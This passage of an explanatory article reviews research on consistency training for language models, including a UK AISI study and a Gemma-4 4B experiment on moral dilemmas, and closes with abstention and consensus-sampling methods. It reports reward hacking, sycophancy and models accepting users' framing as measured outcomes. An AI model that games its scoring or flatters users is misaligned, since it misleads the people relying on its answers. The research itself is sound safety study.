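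Consistency training also relies on a good response to the clean prompt. Without one, Irpan and colleagues warn, the training can teach the model to be "consistently *unsafe*". Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at UK AISI in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained open models to misbehave, then applied seven consistency methods. ACT cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by an average of 55 percentage points, but it raised sycophancy by 19 points. In three quarters of the runs across all seven methods, sycophancy did not fall.

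Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is easy to disrupt because it takes many different forms, whereas agreeing with the user is a simple and stable habit. Retraining models on their own ordinary responses, without any consistency step, also reduced reward hacking by 7 points, so some of the benefit may come from retraining alone. Sycophancy rose mainly in models without prior instruction training. In one comparison, the rise averaged 20 points for these models and about zero for versions already trained to follow instructions. The result is therefore less worrying for finished chatbots than for models given consistency training early in development.

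The risk is smaller when the right answer is known. For a logic problem, a developer can shuffle the premises and train the model to give the correct answer in every order, so that the training rewards accuracy as well as agreement. The results on hint position suggest that this training should use many orders, since a model trained on only a few may remain sensitive to the rest. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to respond alike to paraphrases and to different groups of users where the group shouldn't matter, but many of those prompts have no known right answer.

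### Steadier moral verdicts that are no better

One way to train without an answer key is to reward good arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) did this with Gemma-4 4B, a small open model from Google. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*, and used a logic solver to confirm that a person in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both. They then paired each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, to make 780 prompts.

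The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and then judged its own work. It compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Reinforcement learning then made arguments like the winners more likely. The researchers tested the model on other sets of moral questions before and after this training:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
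| Verdict flips when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The verdicts became steadier and more direct, but the model accepted users' assumptions more often and understood fables slightly less well. An audit that only swapped the options would have shown a clear improvement. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the most readily available premise, which is the one in the user's message. They did not test this explanation.

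The rise in framing acceptance is more certain than its level. By the model's own scoring, 5.2 percent of its replies from before training accepted the user's framing, but a larger Gemma model's scoring of the same replies put the figure at 54.3 percent. Acceptance also rose after training by the larger model's scoring, by 4.3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3. Part of the fall in flips may be due to lower sampling noise, because the models answered at temperature 0.7. The researchers trained one small model once in each configuration, though two variants of the training also produced steadier verdicts without better judgment.

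The steadiness didn't carry over to other tasks. When the trained model judged which of two human-written arguments was better, its preference changed with their order in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent before training. Without training, four well-chosen examples in the prompt lowered the original model's flip rate on the moral questions to 2.1 percent, while its acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29 percent.

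### Leaving a tie visible

Steadiness is most valuable when the model's usual verdict is right and the changes in the prompt are irrelevant. It also has some value in close cases, because two people who send the same request should get the same treatment. But a steady verdict can make a close case look settled. If a model blames no one for a quarrel in 10 of 15 runs and blames the narrator in the other 5, the result of a majority vote over many runs will nearly always be that no one was at fault. Someone asking for advice would learn more from seeing the split.

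A system can instead give a verdict only when enough runs agree, such as at least four of five. With that threshold, it abstains 62 percent of the time when the model is evenly divided between two verdicts, but only about 2 percent of the time when the model reaches one verdict 95 percent of the time. This catches many even splits but not consistent errors, because the system abstains just as rarely when the verdict the model reaches 95 percent of the time is wrong.

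Abstaining may raise accuracy by reducing the number of questions answered. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) therefore presents each question in eight ways and reports both how often all eight answers agree and how often the unanimous answers are right. A model can also learn to declare ties where there are none. With the four examples in its prompt, Gemma-4 4B called 32 of 587 clear-cut moral scenarios irresolvable, compared with 5 without them.

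*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) applies abstention to whole responses from several models. The system picks one of k models at random, samples a response, and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the response) / (average of all k probabilities)

The system abstains if it accepts no response within a fixed number of tries. With three models and s = 2, it always accepts a response that all three models are equally likely to give, and never accepts one that only a single model could produce. A smaller s makes the output safer but leads to more abstentions. The method can't filter out a harmful response that all the models are equally likely to give.
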